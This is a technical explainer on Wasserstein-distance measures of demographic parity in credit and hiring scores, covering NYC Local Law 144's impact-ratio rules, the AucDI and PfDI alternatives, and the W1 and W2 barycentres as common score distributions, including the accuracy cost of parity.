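Newer tests address related questions, but an auditor should check what they compare. *Testing Fairness with Utility Trade-offs* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tests two conditions together: that the gap in selection rates, averaged over all thresholds, is at most a tolerance ε, and that the decisions' expected benefit is at least r. The test calculates how far the sample of applicants' features would have to move to meet both conditions, and rejects the hypothesis that both hold if this distance is larger than chance would explain. It is conservative, meaning that in large samples its false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level and may be lower.

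However, Chen and colleagues calculate the gap by applying each group's scoring rule to the same population of applicants. A model that ignores group membership has one rule for everybody, so its gap is zero by this definition. Its scores can still differ between the groups if, for example, their incomes differ. The definition matches strong parity when the features have the same distribution in both groups, which is rarely true of loan applicants.

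*Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models* (Li, Park and Dao Duc, 2026) uses a similar method to test whether the groups have equal average predictions or equal average errors. Neither condition amounts to strong parity. In the paper's simulations, the test took 2.66 seconds on average, against 35.92 for a permutation test, and gave fewer false alarms, though the permutation test was slightly better at finding differences in small samples. Speed is less of a concern in a permutation test of W1 between scores, because the auditor sorts the merged list only once and each shuffle then needs a single pass through it.

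### What a small distance leaves open

Suppose the auditor has enough data to make noise negligible, and W1 is 0.01. The gap might be one percentage point or less at every threshold. But it could also be that everyone in one group scores 0.50 and everyone in the other scores 0.51, as in the earlier comparison of distances, and a threshold between those scores would separate the groups completely.

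*Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) treats this tolerance of small shifts as an advantage, because a measure of inequality should approach zero as two groups' score distributions get closer. That makes sense when the score is a price or a wage, since a difference of 0.01 then costs people very little. But when a lender applies a threshold to the score, the same difference can decide who gets a loan.

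W1 limits how much of the scale can have large gaps. On a scale from 0 to 1, W1 is the average gap across thresholds, so gaps of more than 10 percentage points can occur at a share of at most W1/0.1 of the thresholds. If W1 is 0.01, that share is a tenth, which may include the lender's threshold.

To limit the largest gap, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, we also need to know how tightly the scores can bunch together. Suppose neither group's density exceeds C, so an interval of width w contains at most a share Cw of either group. Zhao proves that the largest gap is then at most 2√(C × W1).

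A drawing of the two distribution functions shows why this limit exists. Suppose the gap between them is D at some threshold. The gap can shrink by at most C per unit in either direction, so it takes a distance of at least D/C to close. The area between the functions therefore contains two triangles, one on each side of the threshold, with height D, base D/C and a combined area of D²/C. W1 is the whole area between the functions, so it is at least D²/C. D is therefore at most √(C × W1), which is half of Zhao's bound.

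If the scores are spread evenly over the scale, C is 1. A W1 of 0.01 then guarantees that no gap exceeds 20 percentage points by Zhao's formula, or 10 by the triangle argument. If the scores can be four times as dense in places, both limits double.

The square root makes these guarantees weak. To rule out gaps above 5 points when C is 1, W1 must be at most 0.0025, even with the sharper bound. Noise alone would produce an estimate of that size unless each group had more than 31,000 people. An auditor worried about the largest gap should calculate it directly, by taking the largest difference between the two distribution functions across the merged list. This estimate is also noisy, since chance alone produces an average of about 0.039 for two groups of 1,000, but it needs no assumption about density.

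The density bound does not apply when many people share exactly the same score, as when a decision tree sorts all applicants into a few categories. But if both groups' scores are always multiples of 0.1, any gap extends across at least one whole step of the scale, so the largest gap is at most W1/0.1.

In practice, training for a smaller Wasserstein distance can shrink the largest gap, but not reliably in every run. Zhao trained neural networks on law school data with a penalty on the distance between the groups' internal features, the numbers the network uses to compute its prediction. The largest gap averaged 0.296 without the penalty and 0.048 with the heaviest one. The error bar on the 0.048 average, from five runs, was 0.059, so some of the networks may have had much larger gaps.

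As a developer improves a model and W1 approaches zero, the gap in selection rates can persist at some thresholds. Suppose that everyone in group A scores 0.50, while everyone in group B scores 0.51 in the first version, 0.501 in the second, 0.5001 in the third, and so on. At a threshold of 0.505, the gap disappears from the second version onwards. But if people must score above 0.50 to be selected, every version selects all of group B and nobody from group A.

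If both groups' distributions approach the same limit, the gap goes to zero at every threshold except possibly where the limit has many people on a single score. If the limit has no such concentrations, the largest gap also goes to zero. If the distributions never settle, only the average gap has to go to zero, and a large gap can keep returning at a particular threshold.

### Changing the scale changes the distance

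A developer can reduce W1 by stretching and squeezing parts of the score scale, or halve it by halving every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The problem can also arise unintentionally. The output of a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, can be each applicant's probability of repayment, p, or the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Both carry the same information, but they give different values of W1.

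Dividing W1 by the range of the scores, as in the credit-score example above, solves the halving problem if the auditor uses the actual range. If the scores now run from 0 to 0.5, dividing by 0.5 restores the original figure, but dividing by the nominal range of 1 leaves it halved. The actual range depends on extreme scores, so a single applicant who scores 1 when everyone else scores below 0.5 roughly halves the result.

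When the score scale is stretched unevenly, the rank-based variant of W1 that Becker and colleagues propose is the appropriate measure. It equals the average gap in selection rates between groups when the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen person, so parts of the scale with many people count for more.

Franks and Miroshnikov (2025) show in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* that the distance can still be interpreted as an average gap when scores are tied, if a person's rank is defined as the share of people who score strictly below them.

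In the four-person groups from the previous section, group A has scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and group B has scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The ranks are 1/8, 2/8, 4/8 and 6/8 in group A and 0, 2/8, 4/8 and 7/8 in group B. Matching the ranks in order gives a distance of 0.0625. Squeezing the ends of the scale, which cut W1 to a tenth of its value, leaves the rank distance unchanged.

The choice of measure can change an audit's conclusions. Becker and colleagues trained a logistic regression on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, then compared men and women separately among high earners and among everyone else. When all thresholds had equal weight, the disparity was larger among high earners (0.161 against 0.118). When it was computed on ranks instead of scores, the disparity was larger among everyone else (0.164 against 0.107). Ranking gives more weight to the low end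 of the scale because most people in these data have low scores.

Ranks are a poor choice when the score is a price and people care about dollars, because they discard the size of the differences. They also depend on who else is in the data. If one group makes up 95% of the applicants, its scores largely determine which thresholds count.

### Weighting the thresholds that people use

W1 also includes gaps at thresholds that a lender never uses. Franks and Miroshnikov, of the credit-card company Discover, point out that developers often have some idea of which thresholds are likely, even if they don't know the final one. They propose averaging the gap across thresholds, weighting each by how likely or important it is. If the threshold for the two four-person groups is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.75 and 0.85, the expected gap is 12.5 percentage points, compared with a W1 of 0.05.

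This weighted average is closer to what applicants will experience, but a value of zero no longer establishes strong parity because the average leaves out thresholds with no weight. A lender may start using one of those thresholds when the economy changes. A company could also put little or no weight on the thresholds where its gaps are largest. It is safer to fix the weights before looking at the results and to report the unweighted W1 as well.

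Franks and Miroshnikov also allow other ways of comparing the two selection rates at each threshold. At a high threshold, a lender might select 2% of one group and 1% of the other. The gap is only one percentage point, but people in the first group are twice as likely to get a loan. This disparity is large under a measure based on the ratio of the rates, like the one New York requires in audits of hiring tools. Another option is to square the gaps, which gives more weight to large ones.

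W1 also does not show which group is disadvantaged. Becker and colleagues therefore split the distance into the parts that come from thresholds favouring each group. In their German credit model, the distance between men's and women's scores among good risks was 0.083, and 99% of it was to women's disadvantage. When they removed sex from the inputs, the distance fell to 0.048 and 93% of it was in women's favour, although a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

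### What to report

Becker and colleagues advise against a fixed pass mark for declaring a model fair or unfair, and recommend looking into the causes of any large disparity. An audit report can help readers to judge the result by including:

- the number of people in each group, how the auditor selected them, and how many of them have tied scores;
- the range of the scores, and W1 for every pair of groups in the score's own units;
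- the formula for any summary over several groups, including whether it counts each pair once or twice;
- the average W1 after shuffling the labels, with the p-value, and a tolerance and margin of error for any claim that the groups are close;
- the largest gap in selection rates, the threshold where it occurs and the group it favours;
- the distance on ranks, if the score's scale is arbitrary or has changed since the last audit;
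- the gaps at the thresholds that decision-makers use, with any weights and the date on which the auditor fixed them.

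## Auditing hiring scores in New York: means, medians and whole distributions

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

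An audit compares groups by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. If the tool gives a yes or no, the auditor computes each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the most selected group. A tool that produces scores has no selection rate until somebody picks a threshold. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which writes the detailed rules and enforces them, has proposed two ways to handle this.

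### From averages to the median

The first draft, in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), compared average scores:

impact ratio = average score of the group ÷ average score of the highest-scoring group

In the draft's invented example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Hispanic women average 47 and white men 86, so the ratio of the women's average to the men's is 0.547.

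If every group has a ratio of 1, the scores satisfy mean parity. But the ratio depends on where the scale starts. For example, averages of 40 and 50 give a ratio of 0.8. Adding 50 points to everyone's score raises the ratio to 0.9, although the differences between candidates, and therefore W1, stay the same.

After public comments, the department dropped this formula in its second draft and compared shares above the median instead. The final rule of April 2023 kept the change. In the City of New York's online code, a group's "scoring rate" is the rate at which its members "receive a score above the sample's median score". If m is the median score of all applicants together, then

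scoring rate = 1 − F(m)

impact ratio = scoring rate of the group ÷ scoring rate of the highest-scoring group

A ratio of 1 for every group therefore means demographic parity at one threshold, the one that selects the top half of applicants. The formula uses only the applicants' order, so stretching or shifting the score scale doesn't change the ratio.

Counting only scores above the median matters when many candidates tie. Suppose a tool gives one, two or three stars to two groups of ten people. In the first group, two people get three stars, six get two and two get one. In the second, one person gets three stars, eight get two and one gets one. The median is two stars, so the scoring rates are 20% and 10%, and the second group's ratio is 0.5. If the auditor also counted people exactly at the median, the rates would be 80% and 90%, and the first group would have the lower rate.

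Neither the law nor the rule sets a pass mark. Recruiters and auditors commonly use the four-fifths convention from American employment practice, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. For two groups of equal size, the median ratio falls to 0.8 when 55.6% of one group and 44.4% of the other score above the overall median, a gap of 11 percentage points.

With small groups, sampling noise can easily produce a ratio below 0.8. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) illustrates the calculation with 168 applicants, including four men and four women who are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. Three of these men and two of these women score above the median, a difference of one person, which gives ratios of 1.00 and 0.67. Auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but each of these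 groups makes up 2.4%.

### Equal ratios, unequal chances

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that neither formula detects bias reliably, because neither takes the whole distribution into account. All four authors worked at Holistic AI, a London firm that audits AI systems and so had a business interest in the rule. The firm had already warned the city, in a January 2023 comment on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page, that the median metric can be misleading when a score distribution has two peaks.

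In their first example, each group's score distribution has only one peak. Both groups' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 50, but their standard deviations differ (6 and 14 in one version). Both official ratios are 1 because the means are equal and half of each group scores above the overall median of 50. At any other threshold, the groups' selection rates differ.

| Threshold | Selected, standard deviation 6 | Selected, standard deviation 14 | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
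|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95% | 76% | 0.80 |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 60 | 5% | 24% | 0.20 |

An employer with a threshold of 60 selects people from the second group at about five times the rate of the first. With a threshold of 40, the employer selects people from the first group at a higher rate.

W1 captures the difference between the two groups. Someone z standard deviations from the mean scores 50 + 6z in the first group and 50 + 14z in the second, so people with the same rank in their groups differ by 8 × |z| points. The average of |z| for a normal distribution is about 0.8, so W1 is about 6.4 points. This means the groups' selection rates differ by about 6.4 percentage points on average across all cutoffs from 0 to 100.

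Both ratios can also fail to detect larger differences. If everyone in one group scores very close to 50, half just above and half just below, while half of the other group scores 0 and half scores 100, the groups have equal means and equal shares above the median. But W1 is about 50 points, half the length of the scale.

Another of the paper's examples is closer to the case of an employer who wants only the best candidates. The lower halves of both groups have the same scores, centred on 30. The upper half is centred on 70 in one group and on 80 in the other. When the scores in the upper halves are tightly bunched, a threshold of 75 selects half of the second group and almost nobody from the first. The median ratio is still about 1, and the ratio of averages is 0.91, well above four fifths. W1 is only about 5 points, less than in the first example, because the groups' scores differ only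 in the upper halves.

### Two measures for the whole range

Filippi and colleagues propose two alternatives that use every possible cut-off. For each p between 0 and 1, the auditor works out what each group's selection rate would be if the lowest-scoring share p of all applicants were rejected, then divides it by the highest group's rate. The median rule uses only the result for p = 0.5.

- AucDI, the "area under the binary disparate impact curve", is a group's average ratio over all values of p.
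- PfDI, the "probability of fair binary disparate impact", is the share of values of p at which the group's ratio is at least 0.8.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The paper weights all values of p equally, but an auditor can give more weight to likely values. The paper uses 0.8 as the pass mark for both measures and notes that other choices are possible.

AucDI differs from W1 in two ways. Like the rank-based distance of Becker and colleagues, it averages over ranks in the applicant pool instead of points on the score scale. It also uses ratios of selection rates instead of differences, which gives more weight to disparities among the few highest-scoring applicants.

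The first example shows the effect of using ratios. If the two groups are equally large, AucDI is about 0.74 for the group with the narrow spread, which is at a disadvantage at high thresholds, and 0.93 for the group with the wide spread, which is at a disadvantage at low ones. PfDI is about 0.61 for the narrow group and 0.87 for the wide group. On both measures, only the narrow group falls below 0.8. W1 weights the two halves of the range equally, and each contributes 3.2 of its 6.4 points.

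An AucDI of 1 for every group implies strong parity, just as a W1 of zero does, but a PfDI of 1 for every group does not. If one group's selection rate were always at least 85% of the other's, both groups would have a PfDI of 1 even if their distributions differed.

### What the company data showed

Filippi and colleagues also had data from a recruitment company that had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and selected those above 50. After removing records with missing values, they had 77,460 candidates. They checked each model by gender and by ethnicity, which makes 20 settings, and compared the ratio under the median rule with the ratio at the company's threshold of 50. In four settings, all involving ethnicity, at least one group had only one of the two ratios below 0.8. The table gives the results for those groups.

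| Model | Group | Ratio of averages | Median ratio | Ratio at 50 | AucDI | PfDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | 0.862 | 0.8005 | 0.786 | 0.761 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Asian | 0.931 | 0.799 | 0.912 | 0.829 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.893 | 0.852 | 0.746 | 0.828 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.903 | 0.879 | 0.775 | 0.839 | 0.66 |

The median rule missed a breach at the threshold the company used in three of the four settings, and falsely indicated one in the fourth. The ratio of averages did worst, never falling below 0.84 for any group in these settings, so the city had good reason to abandon it.

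The three misses make the case against the median rule look stronger than it is. The miss for model 1 is marginal, since 0.8005 and 0.786 lie just on either side of the pass mark. An audit of model 3 would have shown a problem anyway, because the median ratio for Black candidates was 0.72. Only model 5 is a clear case in which a published audit would have shown no problem even though the company's own threshold breached the convention.

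The proposed measures also have problems. AucDI stays above 0.8 for candidates of two or more ethnicities in models 3 and 5, so it misses two of the three breaches. PfDI detects all three, but it gives Asian candidates 0.50 in model 2, where they did well at the actual threshold. Filippi and colleagues acknowledge that PfDI flags more often than the other measures. They recommend computing several measures, and testing the actual threshold when the auditor knows it.

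### The case for one threshold

The median rule has practical advantages. An employer can explain it in a sentence, and a journalist can check the division in the published results. Auditors have no weights or bin widths to choose, so they cannot tune the measure to get a better result. The rule also resembles the selection-rate comparisons that employment lawyers already use, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection describes its calculations as consistent with the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. W1 has no comparable legal history and no agreed threshold for when it is too large.

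A developer can still tune the model to raise the ratio. Suppose that 60 of 100 people in one group score above the median, and 40 of 100 in the other. Moving ten people from the first group to just below the median and ten from the second to just above it raises the ratio from 0.67 to 1. If those twenty people were already close to the median, W1 and the selection rates at higher thresholds barely change.

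The median is also far from the cut-offs that many employers need. In its comment to the city, the hospital system NYU Langone Health reported 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in one fiscal year, or about 29 per position. If an employer hired the top 3.5% of applicants in the example with standard deviations of 6 and 14, it would take about 7% of the more spread-out group and 0.03% of the other. The city could modestly improve the audit by keeping its formula and applying it at several cut-offs, such as those selecting the top half, quarter, tenth and twentieth of applicants, as long as the groups are large enough.

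Pooling data can hide disparities, whichever of these measures is used. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), allows an audit to combine several employers' records even if they used the tool for different kinds of jobs. If men score higher for one job and women for another, the differences can cancel out in the combined data, even when measured by W1. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

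### Enforcement and the rule in late 2026

Enforcement of Local Law 144 began on 5 July 2023. Employers that skip the audit, the publication or the notices face a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. A poor impact ratio does not by itself violate the law, and the department has confirmed that employers need not take any specific action in response to one. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, and the department refers complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

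The rule also applies only when an employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human decision. It doesn't cover an employer that gives the score and an interview equal weight and lets neither overrule the other.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible cases of non-compliance among 32 companies, where the department had found one. Bryq's *NYC Local Law 144* reports instead that the department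 identified no violations during the period. The city promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, along with more money and staff. In a November alert, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. At the federal level, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking disparate impact law, which covers practices that disadvantage a group without an intent to discriminate.

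Pressure for change has focused more on enforcement than on measurement. A May 2026 compilation of the law still lists the 2023 rule as the regulation in force, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page directs employers to the department's rule without mentioning a newer one. For tools that score candidates, audits must still compare the share of each group scoring above the median.

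## Choosing the common distribution and how far to move towards it

Strong demographic parity requires all groups to have the same score distribution but doesn't specify which one. The choice determines whose scores rise or fall and how much accuracy the model loses.

Suppose 80% of a lender's applicants belong to group A and have scores spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8. The other 20% belong to group B and have scores spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7. Group B's score is 0.1 lower than group A's at every rank, so W1 and W2 are both 0.1. To reach parity, the lender picks a common distribution and gives each applicant the score in it that matches their rank within their own group. For example, someone halfway up group B gets the median of the common distribution.

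### Four candidates

The lender could use the advantaged group's distribution. *Matching Code and Law* (Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann, 2017) attributes this choice to Dwork and colleagues. In the example, it raises every score in group B by 0.1 and lowers no one's score. It makes sense only if one group is ahead at every rank. When one group scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and the other 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, as in earlier sections, which group is ahead depends on the threshold.

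Another candidate is the pooled distribution of all applicants' scores. Its distribution function is p_A F_A + p_B F_B, where p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of the applicants. Moving both groups to this distribution therefore keeps the total number of people selected the same at every threshold and changes only the split between the groups, which suits a lender with a fixed amount of money to lend.

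The remaining candidates are the W1 barycentre and the W2 barycentre, which minimises the weighted sum of squared W2 distances. Both weight each group by its share. The table compares the candidates and includes group B's distribution for contrast. The share of changed decisions is averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

| Common distribution | Decisions changed | Average squared change in score | Selected at a threshold of 0.75 |
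|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's (also the W1 barycentre) | 2.0% | 0.0020 | 12.5% |
| W2 barycentre | 3.2% | 0.0016 | 7.5% |
| Pooled | 3.2% | 0.0017 | 10% |
| Group B's | 8.0% | 0.0080 | 0% |

Before any adjustment, the lender selects 10% of applicants at 0.75, all of them from group A.

### The fewest changed decisions

Jiang and colleagues want to reach parity while changing as few decisions as possible. By their Proposition 1, moving a group's scores to a common distribution changes a share of its decisions equal to the W1 distance, if every threshold is equally likely. Over all applicants, the share is

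Σ p_s W1(group s, common distribution)

where the sum runs over the groups s. The distribution that minimises this sum is the W1 barycentre. Jiang and colleagues leave it in this form and compute it numerically, but the area formula for W1 gives an explicit answer. If F is the common distribution function, the sum equals

∫ Σ p_s |F_s(t) − F(t)| dt

The best F(t) can be found separately at each score t. It is the weighted median of the groups' values F_s(t), because this minimizes the weighted sum of absolute differences from them. At most half of the total weight lies below the median and at most half above. These medians never fall as t rises, so together they form a valid distribution function. *Wasserstein medians* (2023) also describes the solution as a weighted median of the groups' distribution functions or quantile functions.

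With two groups of unequal size, the weighted median is always the larger group's value. In the example, moving F(t) a small distance from group A's value towards group B's adds 0.8 times that distance to the sum and removes only 0.2 times it. The W1 barycentre is therefore the larger group's distribution. Jiang and colleagues do not state this result, but it follows from their formula. The method changes only the smaller group's scores, and would lower them if they were higher to begin with.

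The same holds for any number of groups if one of them has more than half of the applicants. With shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, no group has a majority, and the barycentre's distribution function at each score equals the middle of the three groups' values, so it can match one group at low scores and another at high scores.

Two groups of exactly equal size have many W1 barycentres. Any distribution function that lies between the groups' two functions is one, and each changes the same share of decisions, half of W1. Examples are the pooled distribution, the W2 barycentre and either group's own distribution. *Wasserstein medians* gives several explicit ways to choose among tied solutions. The same tie occurs in the SAT example of Feldman and colleagues, in which 500 and 750 both become 625. The midpoint is a convention, because any score from 500 to 750 has the same total distance to the two.

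The W1 barycentre has two advantages that Jiang and colleagues do not mention. Because it takes the median separately at each score, it changes the fewest decisions at every threshold, not just on average, so a lender who never uses most of the scale can still rely on it. It also gives the same people the same decisions if the lender stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others, because the barycentre is rescaled in the same way.

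In practice the pooled distribution can do about as well as the barycentre. Jiang and colleagues tried it as a simpler alternative on their four datasets. With the pooled distribution, the error rate averaged over 100 thresholds was slightly lower on three datasets and slightly higher on the fourth. The remaining disparity between groups was a little larger on all four.

### The least squared change

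The W2 barycentre is easiest to find through the quantile functions. By the rank formula for W2, the weighted sum of squared distances is

∫ Σ p_s (Q_s(u) − Q(u))² du

At each rank u, the number with the smallest weighted sum of squared differences from the groups' scores is their weighted average. The barycentre's quantile function is therefore

Q*(u) = Σ p_s Q_s(u)

An average of nondecreasing functions is also nondecreasing, so Q* is a valid quantile function. *Characterization of barycenters in the Wasserstein space by averaging optimal transport maps* (2012) proves this for distributions on the real line, including random collections of them.

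In the example, the W2 barycentre is spread evenly between 0.38 and 0.78. Everyone in group A loses 0.02 and everyone in group B gains 0.08. With two groups, each group moves by the gap between them multiplied by the other group's share of the population, so the smaller group moves further.

Averaging scores in this way also keeps the overall average score the same, which matters when the score is a price or a wage. Suppose two job candidates have the same rank in their groups, and a salary model assigns $40,000 to the one from a 20% minority and $50,000 to the one from the majority. The W2 barycentre gives both of them $48,000. Chzhen and colleagues point out that the employer pays more for this pair, $96,000 instead of $90,000. But for every minority candidate who gains $8,000, four majority candidates lose $2,000 each, so the total wage bill doesn't change. With the W1 barycentre, both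 would get $50,000 and the wage bill would rise.

Averaging within each rank also preserves the shape of the distributions better than pooling. Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 0.1, one centred on 0.4 and the other on 0.7. Their W2 barycentre is a normal distribution centred on 0.55 with the same standard deviation. The pooled distribution has two peaks and a standard deviation of 0.18, so using it would widen the score gaps between people in the same group, even though both groups had the same spread.

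How far each group moves depends on the power to which the distance is raised. According to *p-Wasserstein barycenters* (2024), the common score at each rank minimizes the weighted sum of the distances to the groups' scores, each raised to the chosen power. With weights of 80% and 20%, matching the groups' shares, the smaller group covers the whole gap under W1, 80% of it under W2 and two thirds of it under W3. As the power grows, the fraction it covers approaches one half, whatever the groups' sizes.

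### The case for the W2 barycentre

Zehlike and colleagues argue for the W2 barycentre over both the advantaged group's distribution and the "median" distribution of Feldman and colleagues. They reason that it keeps scores as close as possible to the originals in squared distance and does not impose a privileged or majority group's distribution on everyone else. They consider squared distance realistic because a score loses usefulness at an increasing rate as it moves away from the truth.

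That is plausible when the score sets a price or a wage, but less so when the lender only compares the score with a threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, raising a score from 0.69 to 0.71 turns a rejection into a loan, and so does raising it from 0.1 to 0.9.

Zehlike and colleagues also prove that adjusting scores to the W2 barycentre minimises the individual fairness error. They define this error as half the average squared change in the gap between the scores of two people in the same group, weighted by group size. The adjustment also keeps people in the same order within their group.

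This result supports the barycentre's shape but not its position on the scale. Adding 0.02 to everyone's adjusted score doesn't change the gap between any two people's scores, so the individual fairness error stays the same. In the 80/20 example, the error is zero for the W2 barycentre, group A's distribution and group B's distribution. A lender who doesn't want to lower anyone's score can therefore choose group A's distribution without changing the score gaps within either group.

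The W2 barycentre also depends on the scale of the scores, unlike the W1 barycentre. If people at the same rank in two equally large groups have repayment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, averaging the probabilities gives 0.7, while averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 0.75. The lender has to decide which scale to use for measuring the scores' accuracy before computing the average.

Zehlike and colleagues also warn that if a usually disadvantaged group happens to score above the barycentre, the adjustment takes away part of its advantage. They recommend comparing the groups' raw scores before adjusting them.

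### The price of parity

In 2020, Chzhen et al. and Le Gouic et al. independently proved that the W2 barycentre gives the most accurate predictions that satisfy strong parity. They also showed exactly how much the parity requirement reduces accuracy.

Let Y be the outcome, for instance 1 if an applicant repays and 0 otherwise. Let r(x, s) be the average outcome among people with features x in group s. No prediction has a smaller average squared error than r. Write E for the average over all people, and let g be any predictor that satisfies strong parity. The theorem states that

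minimum of E(Y − g)² − E(Y − r)² = minimum of Σ p_s W2(r in group s, ν)²

The minimum on the left is over all such predictors g, and the minimum on the right is over all distributions ν. The W2 barycentre attains the minimum on the right, so the least extra squared error is the weighted sum of the groups' squared W2 distances to their barycentre.

The theorem mainly assumes that the model takes each person's group as an input when predicting, and that r has a density in every group, so that no single score is shared by a noticeable fraction of the group. The scores must also have finite variance.

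The proof has three steps.

1. The error splits into two parts. Among people with the same features and group, Y − r averages zero, while r − g is the same for everyone. The product of the two therefore averages zero, and E(Y − g)² = E(Y − r)² + E(r − g)². The extra error is the average squared change in score, E(r − g)².

2. The extra error cannot be smaller than the stated minimum. Strong parity means that g has the same distribution ν in every group. Pairing each person's r with their g gives a coupling between the group's original distribution and ν. Since W2 comes from the cheapest coupling, the average squared change in group s is at least W2(r in group s, ν)². Adding up the groups gives the weighted sum in the theorem, which is smallest at the barycentre.

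3. One predictor reaches the minimum. Because r has a density in each group, people's ranks F_s(r) are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If each person gets the score Q*(F_s(r)), every group ends up with the barycentre's distribution, so strong parity holds. This rule matches scores by rank, which is the cheapest coupling under W2, so the extra error equals the minimum.

Putting the formula for Q* into the last step gives the optimal predictor:

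g*(x, s) = Σ p_k Q_k(F_s(r(x, s))), with the sum over all groups k

To move an applicant's score to the common distribution, the lender finds the applicant's rank within their own group, looks up the score at that rank in every group, and averages these scores, weighting each by its group's share of applicants.

The ranking within each group is relevant to an old objection to parity, that a decision-maker can satisfy it by choosing badly from one group. Xu and Strohmer (2022) reply in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* that the most accurate fair predictor rules this out because it favours the best-qualified people in each group.

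For two groups the price has a short formula. At each rank, group A moves by p_B times the gap between the groups, and group B by p_A times the gap. The average squared change is therefore

p_A × p_B² × W2² + p_B × p_A² × W2² = p_A p_B W2²

because p_A + p_B = 1. In the 80/20 example this is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0016. The four-score groups from earlier sections have a squared W2 distance of 0.005, so with equal shares the price is 0.00125. If each score is the person's true chance of repaying, even the best prediction has an average squared error of 0.1825, because nobody can know in advance who will repay. Parity adds about 0.7% to that. With more than two groups, the price is the sum of p_s p_k W2² over all pairs of groups, counting each pair once.

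The loss of accuracy depends on the groups' sizes as well as the distance between their score distributions. At a given distance, the loss is largest when the groups are equally large. With a 1% minority, it is only about 4% of that maximum. A small overall loss can therefore come with large changes for a few people.

*Learning Pareto manifolds in high dimensions* (Wegel, Kovačević and colleagues, 2025) uses the same quantity to measure unfairness in a simple model. Two equally large groups have normally distributed features that differ only in their means, and the score is a weighted sum of the features. The groups' score distributions are then shifted copies of each other, so the measure, p_A p_B W2², equals the square of half the gap between their average scores.

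Moving the groups to a common distribution other than the barycentre increases the mean squared change in scores by that distribution's squared W2 distance from the barycentre. In the 80/20 example, group A's distribution lies 0.02 above the barycentre, so using it gives a mean squared change of 0.0016 + 0.0004 = 0.0020. A lender can use this to calculate the increase from a distribution chosen for other reasons, such as keeping the number of loans constant.

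### When the assumptions fail

Many models give many people the same score, which violates the density assumption. Le Gouic and colleagues show that a similar result holds if the predictor can use randomness. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of an equally large group scores 0.4 and half scores 0.6. The barycentre has half of its scores at 0.45 and half at 0.55. To match it, the lender would have to choose at random which half of the first group gets 0.45 and which half gets 0.55. The four-score groups need no random choice because each person in one group pairs up with exactly one person in the other.

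A model that doesn't know people's groups can't beat the minimum in the theorem, because the theorem allows predictors that ignore the group. It may do much worse, since it must give the same score to two people with identical features but different groups.

Real models are also less accurate than r. For an imperfect model, the weighted sum of squared distances is still the smallest average squared change that brings its scores to parity, but its prediction error may change by more or less than this. If the model underrates a group compared with the recorded outcomes, raising that group's scores may even reduce the error.

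The recorded outcomes may themselves be biased. Chzhen and colleagues acknowledge this in their salary example, where the market salary the model predicts may be discriminatory. If so, part of the accuracy loss in the theorem is disagreement with biased records.

For example, suppose the scores in the 80/20 example predict performance ratings, and managers rate group B 0.1 too low. A model that predicts the ratings perfectly then has an average squared error of 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.0020 against true performance. The W2 barycentre raises group B by 0.08 and lowers group A by 0.02, so everyone's score ends up 0.02 too low and this error falls to 0.0004. The same adjustment increases the error against the ratings by 0.0016. Using group A's distribution as the common one would remove the error against true performance.

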